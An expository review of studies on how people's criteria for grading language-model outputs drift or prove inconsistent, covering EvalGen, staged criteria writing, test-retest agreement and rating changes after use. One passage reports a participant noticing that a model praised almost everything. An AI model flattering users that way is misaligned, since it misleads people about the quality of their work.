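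Adding a criterion in EvalGen was awkward because participants had to wait for the checks to finish, go past the final screen and start again. Only three went back to revise their criteria, though more than half were interested in doing so if they had more time. The figure of five is therefore the number of people who wanted to add criteria, not the number who did. One participant who graded outputs before choosing criteria said that grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. Another, who chose criteria first, thought that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

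The clearest case of reinterpretation involved the criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns. Two participants at first gave a thumbs down to any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied across outputs, both decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns.

This change could also count as a lower threshold, because both participants still looked for proper nouns but accepted a smaller share of them. Suppose a manager rejects every refund reply without an exact date, then reads thirty vague replies and starts to accept "later this week". She may have reinterpreted the criterion "gives the refund date" or become more lenient, and her grades would be the same either way. The participants' change counts as criteria drift here because they wanted the criterion itself to change.

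All the participants had a criterion against entities with hashtags, which seemed clear until they had to apply it. If an output contained #Nike, one participant did not want Nike on the list at all, while another wanted it listed without the hash sign. Both received the same code, which looked for a hash sign in the output. The code matched the grades of the participant who wanted Nike listed, but not the other participant's.

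Two people can read a rule differently without either having changed their mind. Shankar and colleagues suggest that this disagreement was also a case of drift, because the participant who wanted Nike left out could refine the rule only after grading several outputs. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept the hash sign and others dropped it, began to wonder whether an entity from a hashtag was acceptable without the sign, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The prompt said not to extract hashtags as entities, which could rule out any entity taken from a hashtag or only those that kept the sign. At least part of what participants learned by grading was therefore that the researchers' instructions were ambiguous.

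One of the participants who had relaxed the proper-noun rule mentioned twice that they had graded an output as bad when they didn't think it was, to be consistent with their earlier grades. Someone who looked only at the grades would see a stable standard, even though the participant's opinion had changed. Grades may therefore understate how much people's criteria change, especially among conscientious graders.

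Participants also had to grade each output on every criterion with a single thumbs up or down, and EvalGen treats a thumbs up as meaning that the output meets them all. Three participants found it hard to keep the whole list in mind and wanted to grade one criterion at a time. Some apparent changes in a participant's criteria may come from forgetting a criterion and later remembering it. Another participant said that outputs must always meet some criteria but could sometimes fail others, and wanted to set a different tolerance for each.

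At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged about 3.8. In a preprint of the paper, Shankar and colleagues attributed low confidence in the match mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. The individual ratings give this explanation little support. The five participants who sounded unsure while grading gave an average of 3.6, against 4.0 for the other four, and three of the five gave a 5. Four participants had a more direct reason to be dissatisfied. They noticed that their grades made little difference to certain checks, because all of GPT-4's code for a criterion was based on an interpretation they did not share.

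### How a changed grade affects an automatic check

When a user changes a few grades, a check that used to look accurate can start to look inaccurate. EvalGen compares checks with grades using two figures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject:

coverage = bad outputs that fail at least one check ÷ all bad outputs

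false failure rate = good outputs that fail at least one check ÷ all good outputs

The user's grades determine which outputs are good and which are bad. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs they reject. An output fails if any check rejects it, so adding a check can raise either figure but never lower it. EvalGen combines the two into an alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate. This score is high only if the checks reject most of the bad outputs and pass most of the good ones. In the user study, EvalGen chose the check with the highest coverage among those with a false failure rate of at most 20%.

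Suppose a user grades 10 outputs and marks 4 as bad. A check for proper nouns fails 3 of the 4 bad outputs and 1 of the 6 good ones, so its coverage is 75% and its false failure rate is about 17%, which is within the limit. The user then decides that only most of the entities need to be proper nouns, and changes the grade from bad to good for two outputs that the check had failed. The check now fails 1 of 2 bad outputs and 3 of 8 good ones. Its coverage has dropped to 50%, and its false failure rate has risen to 37.5%, well above the limit. Its alignment score has fallen from 79% to 56%, although the check itself has not changed.

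A developer who saw only the new figures might conclude that GPT-4 had written a poor check. The problem would be harder to fix if the user had relaxed the rule halfway through and never gone back to change the earlier grades. The user might reject an output with two proper nouns out of three early on, then accept a similar one later. Any check that looks only at the share of proper nouns would contradict one of those grades. Several participants realised that they needed to change earlier grades and were glad that EvalGen let them.

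Checks can disagree with a person's grades even when the person's criteria have not changed. Before the user study, Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on 84 summaries of medical conversations and 100 product descriptions, all of which two of the researchers had already graded. The team chose the criteria and gave EvalGen 16 of the grades for each set. The selected checks caught only 33% of the bad medical summaries. They caught 73% of the bad product descriptions but also failed 39% of the good ones. The grades stayed fixed, so something other than changing criteria must have caused the disagreement, such as checks that misapplied a criterion or faults that no criterion covered.

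The same test gives some support for letting people choose the criteria. It compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that generates criteria and checks without human help. On the product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four checks, while SPADE caught 49% with nine, at the same false failure rate. On the medical summaries, the two systems scored the same, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five, including an unnecessary one for a neutral tone.

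### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

Comparing people's criteria before and after they see outputs requires participants who start with only the prompt. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people about nutrition or mathematics teaching. Ten were experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers), and ten were lay users who had received advice from a nutrition professional or help from a tutor or teaching assistant.

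Each participant considered three requests in one field, such as a question about a breakfast cereal or a request for a hint on a half-solved algebra problem. They spent about 10 minutes per request writing criteria from the prompt alone. They then spent about 15 minutes reading three answers from different models, and refined their criteria or added new ones. The researchers also had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generate criteria in the same two steps.

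Before they saw any answers, the experts drew on professional knowledge that the prompt didn't contain. For the cereal question, dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein and fibre. Lay users wanted practical information, plain language and a clear layout. The models' criteria mostly stayed close to the wording of the prompt.

The table gives averages for some of the nutrition themes. The first number in each cell is how many criteria a dietitian, lay user or model wrote from the prompt, and the second is how many they added or revised after seeing the answers.

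| Theme | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable wording | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Visual format | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Facts about food and diet | 5.0 → 4.2 | 5.4 → 2.4 | 10.0 → 6.4 |
| Dietary management | 3.4 → 3.6 | 2.2 → 1.4 | 3.6 → 8.2 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |

The dietitians mainly added criteria about presentation. None of them wrote a criterion about understandable wording or visual format from the prompt alone, but after reading the answers they averaged 5.6 criteria on the two themes combined. The mathematics teachers also went from no criteria on visual format to an average of 1.8.

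The lower counts after reading do not show that people dropped criteria. A dietitian who wanted the model to ask follow-up questions both before and after reading the answers had no reason to write that criterion again, so it would add nothing to the second count. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the answers could have narrowed people's focus, but the lower counts are not good evidence of that.

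Experts and lay users also added criteria when an answer left something out or got something wrong. When one answer about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both. Lay users asked for a calorie threshold and the number of calories that would keep a person's weight steady. The models' criteria mostly described what the answers already contained, rather than responding to gaps and errors, and sometimes contradicted the experts' criteria. For example, one model added a criterion that the answer should relate refined grains to the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian added one against using the term at all.

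Szymanski and colleagues also report that the criteria of experts, lay users and models converged once all of them had seen the same answers. After reading an answer that began by calling the cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should state right away whether a product is suitable. Experts whose first criteria were about clinical or mathematical precision added criteria about encouragement after reading answers with an encouraging tone. One model added a criterion requiring the cereal's sugar content after it was given an answer that mentioned it.

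The counts only partly support this convergence. Dietitians and lay users moved closer on visual format, with dietitians going from 0 to 1.4 and lay users from 1.8 to 1.6. But the three groups moved apart on understandable wording, where their averages ranged from 0 to 1.2 before they saw the answers and from 0.4 to 4.2 afterwards. The evidence for convergence is therefore mainly individual criteria that resemble features of the answers.

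It is also hard to tell how many of the additions came from seeing the answers. The researchers asked everyone to refine or extend their criteria and gave them more time for this than for the first attempt. Some people might have thought of readable wording after another 15 minutes with the prompt alone. A comparison group that reviewed its criteria without seeing any answers would have shown how many additions came from further thought.

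### Separate criteria and a single impression

Adding a criterion to a list helps only if people can judge it separately from the others. In *Plausibility as Failure*, three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. In the first round, they scored answers from 1 to 5 on many named criteria and explained their scores. In the second, they answered questions about the qualities of the answers, but the form no longer named the criteria. In the third, they only reported whether an answer contained particular problems. Two analysts also judged the answers, then studied the evaluators' scores and comments.

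The evaluators often justified a score on one criterion with a reason that belonged to another. When they scored correctness, for example, they commented on how much detail the answer gave, and they confused relevance with consistency. Sometimes they gave a high score with a negative comment. The analysts concluded that the evaluators had merged the criteria into a few overall impressions of how complete, clear and natural an answer was. The evaluators tended to favour long answers with many references, even when the references were unreliable or had little to do with the question.

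Even when evaluators noticed the same fault, they could score the answer differently. For a question about planning a journey to a meeting, one evaluator gave the answer the lowest score for relevance because it lacked an actual train timetable. Another noted that the timetable and travel costs were missing and gave a middling score. The third gave the highest score without comment.

Nisbett and Wilson's students, who found a teacher's accent irritating because they disliked him, made a similar mistake. If an overall impression determines the separate scores, adding "names the refund date" to a rubric may change what a manager writes on the form but not which reply she prefers. Similarly, a participant in the EvalGen study who disliked an output might have given it a thumbs down first and looked for a reason afterwards. In that case, they may have added a new criterion after judging the output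 by a standard they already held.

*Plausibility as Failure* is weaker evidence that judgements changed over time. All three evaluators belonged to the six-person research team, and the questions and the scoring form changed from round to round. The paper describes evaluators gradually coming to accept speculation as good enough, but the new questions or the simpler form could also explain this. The analysts also decided which criterion each comment belonged to, so an evaluator who took "relevance" to include consistency would have looked confused to them, even if she was only using a broader definition.

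### Discovery, creation or narrowed attention

When someone writes down a criterion only after reading outputs, the outputs may have reminded them of a standard they already held. Or the person may have created the standard in response to the outputs. The outputs may also have drawn the person's attention to what was on the page and away from other things that matter just as much.

Some of the evidence fits the view that people discover standards they already hold. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria, and the researchers noted participants' delight when a suggestion captured something they had struggled to put into words. This would be expected if people recognise their standards more easily than they can list them. The dietitian who ruled out the paleo diet also had a criterion against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. She was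 probably applying a general objection to a case she hadn't thought of, much as Sadler's markers notice qualities in an essay that nobody had listed.

But the feeling of recognition can mislead. In the preprint by Shankar and colleagues, one participant deleted a few suggestions and decided the rest covered everything they wanted. While grading, the participant later doubted the hashtag rule, and they rated the match between checks and grades a 1, the lowest rating in the study.

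The proper-noun criterion is a better example of people creating a criterion. Both participants first rejected outputs that broke the strict rule, then relaxed it after seeing what the model tended to produce. If the model had returned only proper nouns, they would have had no reason to change the rule. Shankar and colleagues conclude that some criteria depend on the particular outputs people see and cannot be defined in advance. But the two participants might have wanted a useful list of entities all along, and changed only the rule when they realised it rejected useful lists.

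Szymanski and colleagues raise the possibility that narrowed attention affected their own results. What they observed may have been partly genuine drift in people's criteria and partly a reaction to the specific characteristics of the answers. They compare such reactions to overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it performs badly on new data. They also cite research on belief updating, which suggests that people who see the same evidence tend to shift in the same direction. They worry more about these reactions in experts, whose criteria are supposed to reflect professional standards, than in lay users, whose role is partly to react to what they read.

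Narrowed attention can't be the whole explanation, because people also asked for things the answers lacked, such as a calorie threshold. The models' criteria are closer to what narrowed attention alone would produce, because they covered only features already in the answers. But the researchers gave the models only minimal instructions, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might be better at identifying omissions.

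New facts can also change a verdict. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, participants revised some ratings after consulting websites, other models or other people, and their trust ratings showed the clearest systematic change. The people who graded tweets or wrote criteria about nutrition mostly read the outputs, so they had less chance to find out whether an answer worked. But they did learn facts about the models, such as how often GPT-3.5-Turbo returned something other than a proper noun.

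An experiment could separate these explanations better than observation does. To test for narrowed attention, researchers could remove an important point, such as advice to see a doctor, from every answer. If people who read the answers then mentioned that point less often than people who spent the same time with only the prompt, the answers would have narrowed their attention. To test for creation, researchers could randomly assign graders to start with a weak or a strong model's outputs, have both groups grade the same later series, and check whether they still read the proper-noun rule differently.

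Shankar and colleagues want people to grade outputs and refine their criteria at the same time, while Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write criteria before they see any output, so that their record of professional standards isn't influenced by the answers. The experts would then review outputs if there is enough time and money. Both teams may be right about the tasks they studied. Dietitians already know to limit added sugar before they read a model's answer about cereal, but few people have a settled view about hashtags in lists of entities. Szymanski and colleagues have not tested their workflow in practice, or checked whether criteria written this way lead to more reliable scores.

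### Whether criteria ever settle

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would help people's criteria settle, though they acknowledge that forty minutes may be too short. Participants changed their criteria to fit the outputs, so the researchers think new outputs could prompt further changes however long someone had been grading. They infer that no one can determine criteria completely before people have judged outputs.

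Shankar and colleagues compare graders to court judges, whose criteria are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving. One participant said that people know a bad output when they see it. The remark recalls a 1964 obscenity case in which US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography and wrote "I know it when I see it". The legal scholar Paul Gewirtz argued that this kind of subjective judgement can be rational, and that judges should be free to say that a decision is the best they can do for now and that they will keep thinking. Shankar and colleagues ask whether graders are in the same position. If they are, there may be no true set of labels for a program like EvalGen to recover.

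Stewart, however, could have given consistent verdicts without a definition. Some of EvalGen's participants changed both their verdicts and their definitions, so they are more like Gewirtz's judge, who keeps thinking, than like Stewart.

The argument also leaves out the difference between new outputs from the same model and outputs from a new model. While the model and prompt stay the same, a grader should meet fewer and fewer new types of fault, and changes to the criteria could become rare. If the developer then switches models, new faults appear and the criteria may change again. Because criteria depend on outputs, there is good reason to expect this second round of changes, but less reason to think that the first would never end. To test this, researchers would need to have people grade one model's outputs for many hours and then change the model. The EvalGen sessions lasted 75 minutes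 at most, and Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not have time to revise their criteria repeatedly.

Nine people are also too few to show how common criteria drift is. Even in a random sample of developers, a result of five out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 21% to 86%. But these nine volunteered after reading a post about the difficulty of validating checks, so they may have been unusually alert to problems with their own criteria. The averages in the nutrition study come from only five people in each group, so a single dietitian who wrote ten criteria about wording would raise her group's average by two.

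Neither team had participants regrade an output after they had forgotten their earlier verdict, so some of the changes could be inconsistency. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule explained what they had changed and why, so inconsistency is unlikely in their case. Where someone changed a grade without giving a reason, there is no way to tell whether inconsistency was the cause.

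## Asking the same person to rate the same output twice

Researchers measure inconsistency by asking people to judge the same output again after they have had time to forget their first judgment. Such checks are common in physiotherapy and speech pathology but rare in research on language.

### Measuring agreement with oneself

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a person's repeated judgements of the same thing match. For verdicts such as "hateful" or "not hateful", the simplest measure is the percentage of items that get the same label both times. Someone who labelled at random would still match themselves on about half the items, so researchers often also report Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

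kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a person repeats 74.5% of their labels and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.745 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.49.

Scores from 0 to 10 need a different measure, because a change from 6 to 7 matters less than a change from 2 to 9. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from lasting differences between the things people scored. One common version is

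intraclass correlation = lasting differences ÷ (lasting differences + shift between occasions + random variation)

where each term is a variance. Suppose a manager scores a varied set of refund replies twice. The lasting differences between the replies have a variance of 4, her random variation has a variance of 1, and she is equally generous on both days. The intraclass correlation is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. If she were one point more generous the second time, an ordinary correlation would stay the same, but this measure would fall.

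The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the replies differ. If they were similar, with a variance of only 1, it would drop to 0.5 even though the manager was no less consistent. A low value can therefore mean that the judge is inconsistent or that the replies differed little.

### How often people repeat their own labels

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) reports a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing that found only 56 reporting how well annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of these were about machine translation. Where the papers gave enough detail to tell, most annotators had rated the items again in the same session, when they could easily remember their first answers.

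The researchers then had 16 people label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks included judging whether a text was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. On average, people gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The figure was lowest for judging sentiment (69.2%) and highest for deciding whether a word referred to something (80.5%). Earlier annotators had disagreed on these texts, so self-agreement on ordinary texts would probably be higher.

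Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found almost the same figure for hate speech. Their 22 annotators labelled 96 texts twice, between two and eight weeks apart, and repeated 74.5% of their labels. The majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of the texts, which suggests that much of the individual inconsistency cancelled out. If the annotators had all become much stricter, more of the majority labels would have changed.

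One of these annotators repeated only 20% of their labels, far fewer than someone labelling at random would. That person had passed every attention check, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The checks used clear-cut examples of hate speech, so the annotator could have passed them while calling almost everything hateful in one round and only the clearest cases hateful in the other.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that researchers compare how often people agree with their own earlier labels and how often they agree with each other. People who repeat their own labels but disagree with one another probably have different, settled views. If people agree neither with themselves nor with one another, the item may be ambiguous or the labelling careless. It should be rare for people to agree with one another each time but not with their own earlier labels. That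 would happen if everyone's values changed in the same way, perhaps after a major public event. Only 9% of the texts in the paper's experiment fit this last pattern.

The scheme is still only a proposal. Two experts classified texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their categories did not explain the agreement figures, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

None of this early work asked people which of two model answers they preferred, the kind of judgement that developers use to train models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of such judgements. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to personal information about the participant and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

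| First choice | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The researchers chose pairs of answers that differed substantially, so people might be even less consistent when the answers are more alike. However, the 68% consistency rate counts a switch to "about the same" as inconsistent, so people reversed their preference in less than the remaining 32% of cases.

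A simple model shows what 68% could mean. Suppose that each participant has a lasting preference, that each judgement matches it with probability q, and that there are no ties. Two judgements agree if both match the preference or both miss it, which has a probability of

q² + (1 − q)²

Suppose each judgement has a 0.8 probability of matching the person's lasting preference, independently of the other judgement. The two judgements then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so people could disagree with themselves on almost a third of the pairs even if their preferences never changed. Some participants might have changed their minds, though, and two judgements per pair aren't enough to tell how many did.

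Because slight preferences had low consistency, the researchers excluded them when they trained and tested a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer. The difference between 58.6% and 73.9% could easily be chance in a sample this small, though people would plausibly be less consistent when they see little difference. Excluding slight preferences gives cleaner data, but it also removes the cases where people's competing criteria are most evenly balanced. Someone who slightly prefers a warm reply without a date to a brisk one with a date may be giving the developer useful information about that trade-off.

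Some judgements of model outputs seem to be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, then, after a substantial delay, rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. The paper reports that annotators' second ratings agreed closely with their first. But annotators agreed much less with one another about similarity of meaning than about similarity of form (0.329 against 0.606, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each annotator may have had their own steady idea of "similar meaning". These results may not apply to preferences, because judging similarity doesn't require people to decide what they want.

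### Sixty-three researchers and one repeated idea

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Lingyu Zhang, Mitchell Wang and Boyuan Chen set out to measure changes in people's standards directly. They recruited 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University and surveyed them twice, a median of 23 days apart. In each survey, every participant rated six research ideas from a language model and one from a published paper in or near their own field. The human-written idea was the same in both surveys and served as a control. Participants did not know that it would return, and a language model had rewritten it in the same format as the others.

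Participants scored each idea on eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. The intraclass correlation for the control idea's overall score was 0.586 (95% confidence interval 0.348 to 0.759), which Zhang, Wang and Chen call moderate. Each participant rated only one control idea twice, so the correlation doesn't separate people's taste from their general leniency, and someone who gives every idea an 8 would look perfectly reliable.

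To find out how large a change in one person's score would have to be to count as real, the team first estimated the standard error of measurement, the typical random error in a single score. This was 1.585 points. A difference between two scores contains the error of both, so the smallest change that stands out from random error at the 95% level is

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

A researcher who gave the idea a 4 the first time and an 8 the second could therefore just have been inconsistent.

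Averages over many people can reveal smaller changes because random errors tend to cancel out. The control idea's average score rose by 0.44 points (confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), but the rise was not statistically significant (P = 0.121). If people's standards had not shifted, an average change at least this large would still occur about one time in eight.

The size of the rise also depended on a few people. Without the most extreme participant, it shrank to 0.31 points, which implies that this one person had raised their score by eight or nine points. Only one of the eight ways of handling outliers gave a significant result, a rise of 0.48 points after removing three participants (P = 0.036).

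Zhang, Wang and Chen describe these results as drift, but the data show inconsistency more clearly than a shift in one direction. The average rise of 0.44 accounts for only about 4% of the mean squared change in people's ratings. The rest comes from individual ratings moving up or down by different amounts. Some people may really have become stricter or more lenient, but one repeated idea is not enough to distinguish that from random variation.

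The separate dimensions varied in reliability too. The table shows how well each participant's two scores for the control idea agreed, measured with a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. It also shows how many points the overall score rose, across all the ideas, when a dimension's score rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

| Dimension | Agreement between the two scores | Points added to the overall score |
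|---|---|---|
| Acceptability (social, legal and political) | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Originality | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Departure from established thinking | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Effectiveness | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Ease of implementation | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Applicability to the problem | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Clear link between action and outcome | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Clarity of language | 0.28 | 0.55 |

The three dimensions with the most influence on the overall score were also the ones people scored least consistently. The confidence intervals are wide, so this pattern could be partly chance. But people may also have scored clarity partly by how much they liked the idea, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students rated the teacher's accent by how much they liked the teacher. Clarity scores would then follow the overall score closely and change whenever it did. Alternatively, the ideas may have barely differed in clarity because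 a language model had written them all up, which would make kappa low even if people were fairly consistent.

The researchers also tested whether the weights of the eight dimensions had changed between the waves and found no significant change (the smallest P value was 0.071 after correction for multiple tests). They conclude that the structure of people's judgement stayed the same while their leniency shifted. If both conclusions are right, people changed how strictly they scored but not their criteria.

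But the test of the weights could have missed changes. It estimated average weights for the whole group, so if half the participants came to care more about originality and half less, the average would stay the same. And everyone scored the same eight dimensions both times, so the study could not show whether anyone had started to care about another dimension.

The study does not show that people can state their criteria accurately. Before each survey, participants rated how important each dimension was to them. The researchers used these ratings to weight each participant's scores for the control idea, and the combined score strongly predicted the overall score. However, almost any sensible average of eight favourable scores would predict a favourable overall score. The study would show that people knew their own weights only if their stated weights predicted the overall score better than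 equal weights or someone else's.

### Correcting for drift with a repeated item

The team also wanted to know whether a system that learned from people's ratings would pick ideas they liked better. For each participant, a language model generated 100 ideas, and an automatic evaluator picked the best six. In wave 1, the evaluator used weights the researchers had chosen. The researchers then adjusted the evaluator to match the wave 1 ratings, and it picked six ideas from the same 100 for wave 2.

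The ideas in wave 2 scored 0.29 points higher on average, which looks like an improvement. But the control idea had risen by 0.44 points without changing at all. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the control idea from their change on the AI ideas:

corrected gain = change in the AI ideas − change in the control idea

For example, if someone's average for the AI ideas rose from 4.0 to 4.5 while their score for the control idea rose from 6 to 7, their corrected gain would be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The average corrected gain over all participants was −0.156, so the apparent gain disappeared.

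The confidence interval for this average runs from −0.766 to 0.454, so it includes gains larger than the original 0.29. The correction adds uncertainty because each participant's change on the control idea comes from just two scores. If the new ideas really were 0.29 points better, a study of this size would detect the gain only about one time in six, according to a rough calculation from the interval. The result is a good reason to doubt the improvement, but it doesn't rule one out.

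The correction also assumes that scores for both kinds of idea would have drifted by the same amount, which might not be true. The control idea scored much higher than the AI ideas in both waves, and people might have appreciated it more after reading a dozen weaker ones. They might also have found it easier to follow the second time, which could not happen with a new AI idea. In either case, subtracting the control idea's rise would understate the real gain.

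Other results from the study give some reason to doubt the assumption. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas in wave 2 had already appeared in wave 1. Without these repeats, the gain was 0.57 before correction and 0.12 after it (P = 0.703). Since all six ideas together gained only 0.29, the repeated ideas can hardly have risen at all. This estimate is approximate because it treats every participant as having the average number of repeats, but it suggests that scores for AI ideas did not drift upwards as the control idea's did.

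A separate group of 24 people rated the same seven ideas, six from the model and one from a paper, in both waves. Their scores rose by 0.13 points on average (confidence interval −0.24 to 0.51). Zhang, Wang and Chen take this as evidence that familiarity with the survey does not raise scores. But if researchers' standards were generally becoming more lenient, this group's scores should have risen too. Subtracting this group's 0.13 instead of 0.44 would leave a gain of 0.16 for all the AI ideas, or 0.44 for the new ones. The interval for this group is too wide to show which correction is right.

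A better test would have people rate ideas from the old and new evaluators in the same wave, without knowing which was which. Any change in leniency would then affect both sets, and the difference between them would show whether the new evaluator was better than the old one. Zhang, Wang and Chen suggest a similar design for future work. Repeated items would still be useful for measuring inconsistency, and for developers who can only compare new ratings with old ones.

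### Ratings that change after people use an answer

In these studies, researchers tried to keep the output and what people knew about it the same. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* instead examined whether people rate an answer differently after they have had a chance to use it. For two weeks, its eight participants used a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with language models about everyday topics. When they later opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, the extension showed them the old conversation and asked whether they would now rate it differently.

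Homework accounted for 69% of the 182 conversations. Participants rated 71 conversations twice on a five-point scale, an average of 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
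| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Participants mostly became more critical, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. With five tests, one result at that level would not be unusual even if nothing had changed. The P value for clarity, 0.068, seems too high given that 29 ratings fell and none rose. The researchers may have tested one average per participant rather than each conversation separately. The test's usual approximation gives 0.068 for four changes in the same direction, so all 29 falls may have come from four people.

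In interviews, participants gave three kinds of reason for revising their views. Some had acted on the answer. One followed a recipe that had looked useful, but found parts of it confusing and needed help from YouTube, though they had not rated that conversation through the extension. Others had checked the answer. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, and a colleague pointed out that it had been repealed. Participants also reconsidered answers when something reminded them what they had asked and what had happened since.

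Learning of the repeal led the participant to lower the answer's accuracy score but did not change their criteria, since they presumably wanted a correct description of the current policy all along. Even a judgement of clarity can change in this way, as it did with the recipe, because instructions may seem clear until someone tries to follow them.

New evidence can also raise a rating. One participant discussed a school project with a model, read several research papers, and then gave the model's answer higher scores for relevance and accuracy.

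Another participant's account is closer to a change in criteria. Answering the same survey questions repeatedly made them notice how often the model was too affirming, and they decided not to take its praise so seriously. They might have wanted honest feedback all along and only learned that the model praises almost everything. Or they might have stopped treating encouragement as a sign of a good answer. To test this, a researcher could show them encouraging feedback that they knew was accurate. If they still rated it lower than they would have before, their criteria had probably changed.

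The study can't show how much of the change came from new evidence, because the follow-up question may have encouraged people to revise their ratings, and some ratings would have changed through inconsistency alone. The extension asked for a second rating only after a matching email. Asking people to re-rate a random selection of conversations without a matching email would show how often ratings change anyway. The study is still a reason to be careful with long gaps between ratings, which give people more time to forget their first rating but also more time to find out whether the answer was any good.

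### Telling drift from inconsistency

If people's standards drift steadily, their agreement with themselves should keep falling as the gap between ratings grows, whereas a decline caused only by forgetting their first answers should level off once they have forgotten them. Two older studies reviewed by Abercrombie and colleagues found that self-agreement fell when the gap lengthened, from a few minutes to a few days in one and from a week to a month in the other. Fading memory could explain much of this. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found no further decline between two and eight weeks, though they had few data points, and the length of the gap had no significant effect in the study of research ideas. These results show little sign of steady drift over a few weeks.

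A third rating would help distinguish inconsistency from changing standards more than a longer gap would. Suppose a manager rates the same replies in January, March and May. If she is only inconsistent, her January ratings should match her March and May ratings equally well. If her standards are drifting, her January and May ratings should match each other less well than consecutive ratings do. If her standards changed once, in February, her March and May ratings should match each other better than either matches January's.

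Researchers could also detect changes in one person by repeating more items. If random errors are independent, the smallest detectable change in a person's average score shrinks with the square root of the number of repeated items. For the scientists, it would fall from 4.4 points with one idea to 2.2 with four and about 1 with twenty. Researchers could then detect that a participant had become more lenient if they raised all twenty scores by about a point. Zhang, Wang and Chen repeated only one idea to keep the survey short, and repeating twenty would make it tiring.

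Changes that cancel out on average can still follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who read three Sumerian myths three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Each time, the reader divided the text into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return". The reader placed the boundaries fairly consistently, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. The reader had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the lower consistency.

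In two of the myths, the reader tended to use much the same sequence of labels each time but start a label one step earlier or later. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing a test for it, and the study had only one human reader, so it may not apply to others. But people who grade model outputs could be inconsistent in a similar way. A manager might object to the same sentence in a refund reply each time, but call it cold in January and evasive in March. If she marked the sentence and named the fault, researchers could see that she was still objecting to the same sentence.

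## Votes on unchanged models from 2023 to 2024

A small change in standards shared by many people is hard to detect with 63 researchers and one repeated idea. Chatbot Arena has collected votes from hundreds of thousands of visitors, enough to distinguish a rise of one or two percentage points a month from individual inconsistency. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used the site's public log to examine whether people judged the same models more harshly over time.

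### Fixed models and four buttons

A visitor to Arena writes a prompt, reads two anonymous answers side by side, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation should not affect the result.

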